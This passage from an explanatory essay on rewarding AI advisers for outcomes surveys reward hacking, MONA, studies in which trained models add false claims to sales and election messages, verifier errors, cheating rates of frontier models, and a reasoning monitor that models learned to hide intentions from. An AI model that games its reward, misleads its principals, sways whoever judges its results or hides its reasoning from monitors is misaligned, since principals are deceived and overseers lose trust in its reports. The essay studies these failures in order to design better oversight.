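The main experiments used the second way. Even a prediction market can bring the problem back. Traders may notice that a trick will earn a high reward and bid up its price, leading the overseer to reward the trick without recognising it. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned.

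This is an objection to hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. Farquhar and colleagues would rather rate advice in foresight and find other remedies for flattery. But they acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. Hindsight simulation helps with flattering advice. The plans that MONA guards against are mainly a concern for more capable systems, and Farquhar and colleagues said in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

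MONA can also make an agent perform worse. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have forecast a poor result from that move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In theory, MONA finds the best possible strategy if the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts instead correctly value each step assuming an expert will take over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With noisy forecasts in the grid game, the agent had to look several steps ahead to perform well, but looking too far ahead brought back the cheating.

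Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in the grid game with ones learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to cheat, so we can't yet tell whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

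### Earning the reward without giving good advice

An adviser can exploit an outcome reward by causing the event it predicted, which doesn't require a long secret plan. Suppose the adviser has an email account and forecasts that a competitor will cut its price. It can make the forecast come true by leaking the launch price to the competitor. Even without email, an adviser may be able to make a forecast come true just by publishing it, as in the bank run example.

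It can also steer the principal towards goals that are easier to measure or meet. If the company lowers its sales target from 10,000 units to 6,000 on the adviser's recommendation, its chance of success might rise from 40% to 80%, and the adviser can then honestly give the flattering answer. Over many conversations, someone choosing a career might go from wanting useful work to wanting a higher salary, which is easier to measure. Heath describes the same risk in recommendation systems, which can raise their click rates by gradually changing what users like.

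An adviser can get more reward by avoiding bold recommendations when the reward counts successes and ignores their size. Suppose a cautious product has a 90% chance of earning $1 million, a bold one has a 30% chance of earning $10 million, and a failure earns nothing. The bold product is worth $3 million on average and the cautious one $0.9 million, but an adviser that gets one point per success would score three times as much on average by recommending the cautious one. Giving the adviser a share of the profit would correct this, but it would also encourage the adviser to delay costs until after its reward is calculated, for example by recommending ten-year guarantees when the reward depends on three years of profit.

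Finally, the adviser can influence the resolver, as in the toy example of blocking the camera. If an employee decides whether the launch met its target, the adviser can suggest counting deliveries to shops as sales. It can also make its progress reports more positive when a language model reads them before deciding.

### Sales, votes and clicks

The choice of outcome also matters. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the message they preferred, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict their comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

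Another model then checked the messages for false or misleading claims. A trained model that was no better than the original would win 50% of comparisons against the original.

| Task and model | Comparisons won after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
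| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. For example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the model said the case was soft and flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

The study's headline figures sound more dramatic, partly because they give gains in percentage points of comparisons won but harms as relative increases, often from a low base. They pair a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The sales and election pairings also mix figures from different training runs.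 The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by demographic facts such as age and income. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18.0%, and populist rhetoric in elections by 19.3%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The pressure to mislead therefore seems real but depends on the audience.

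These rewards all measured an audience's immediate approval, not what later happened to the buyer, voter or reader. The simulated customers read two pitches and chose one without receiving the product, so they couldn't discover that a watch case advertised as silicone was made of something else. El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but these people also read only descriptions. The findings are therefore better evidence against rewarding first impressions than against rewarding later outcomes.

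However, real companies count sales at the same moment, so a shop that trained its adviser on purchases would reward a decision that buyers make before they can check the claims. The share of buyers who keep the product for two months would be a better measure, because a false claim about the material could then reduce the adviser's reward.

### When wrong answers pass the check

An automatic check can also be an imperfect measure of success. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied what happens when a check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that pass and *q* the share of passing answers that are wrong. Training raises *p*, but the share of answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose 60% of answers pass and half of those are wrong, so 30% are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 70% but the wrong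 share to 60%, only 28% are correct. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers take over, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass.

Wrong answers that pass can take over because training reinforces every passing answer, so the more common they are, the more they contribute to the next update. Learning to produce correct answers can also make some wrong answers more likely, if they share features. In a simple simulation, the outcome depended heavily on what share of passing answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

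A developer can't discover the problem by studying the training records. They contain the prompts, the answers and which answers passed, and would look exactly the same if every passing answer were correct. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitoring program can tell the two cases apart without further evidence of correctness.

They then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

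### How often do current models cheat?

The experiments above were designed to contain loopholes, but several groups now measure how often released models use loopholes in ordinary-looking tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios where an AI agent can cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself.

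Even the lowest rate could matter in daily use. Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2026, tests whether models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, while Gemini and Grok reached 75% and 78%. Instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduced cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating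 in all of its capability evaluations.

Ignorance of what users want doesn't seem to be the main cause of reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring programs while showing that they could recognize this as something users wouldn't want. Gray Swan says that models often learn to do this in training, when a reward for passing a check teaches them to pass without doing the task. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a model trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm then cheated far more on serious ones.

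None of these tests involved an adviser rewarded for a principal's real results. But they show that many current models will exploit an easy loophole, so it is risky to assume that an adviser would not.

### Keeping results without rewarding every route to them

One reply to the case against rewarding outcomes is to reward forecasts and findings but not actions. The company would score the adviser's sales forecast and reward it for finding flaws in the plan, but not for profit. The contract trick would then bring the adviser no direct reward. Developers have trained models with rewards for forecasts and for finding flaws, but those experiments didn't test whether the models would avoid influencing events when they could. Scoring live forecasts also brings back the incentive to steer the company towards predictable options.

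The principal's approval could also serve as a veto instead of a reward. The adviser would earn nothing for pleasing the principal, but the principal could still block a plan that made no sense. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) is the nearest test, though it studied a different check, in which one model read another's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When researchers penalised the flagged reasoning, most of the cheating continued, and the monitored model learned to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore recommends monitoring the reasoning without training strongly against what it contains.

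A veto should stay informative for longer if training doesn't teach the adviser to get past it, but this is hard to arrange. If a blocked plan earns zero, the veto is a penalty. If the developer removes blocked plans from training, only plans that pass can earn a reward, so training still favours whatever gets through. Concealment can also arise without a penalty. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

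Random audits have more direct support. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues checked some of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct training. The correction lowers the probability of the wrong answers that auditors catch, but leaves out any part of that change that would slow the rise in the pass rate. Every passing answer is either right or wrong, so the probability taken from wrong answers goes to right ones. After training, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct with audits of all accepted answers, 95.2% with audits of a random quarter, and 2.2% without audits.

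That is a large improvement, but the model was tiny, the task was artificial and the auditors never made mistakes. Checking a quarter of all accepted answers by hand is also a lot of work, though a language model could do some of it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was very good at spotting clear-cut cheating in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. But neither human nor model auditors can look up the outcome of advice whose results are ten years away.

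Audits can deter cheating as well as correct it. Suppose an undetected trick earns a reward of 1, honest advice earns 0, and auditors recognise every trick they examine. If they examine a quarter of cases at random, a trick earns on average 0.75 minus a quarter of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 3 to make cheating worse than honesty on average. If they recognise only half the tricks they examine, the penalty must exceed 7.

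The broadest proposal is to combine signals with different weaknesses, but how they are combined matters. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinarily trained models were rewarded for each step as well as for the result, and they still cheated. When a developer adds rewards together, a large gain in one can offset a poor score in the other. Suppose an honest plan scores 0.9 with the overseer and 0.5 on results, while a dishonest plan scores 0.4 and 1.2. The dishonest plan has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.4. If the overseer first rejects every plan it scores below 0.7, only the honest plan remains.

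In the compromise in Ought's post, the supervisor chooses which decisions are acceptable, and predicted results determine which of those is taken. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed it without testing it. It would stop an obviously dishonest plan, but each of the contract terms at the start of this section looked ordinary on its own, so the supervisor could accept them all. The predicted profit would then count in their favour.
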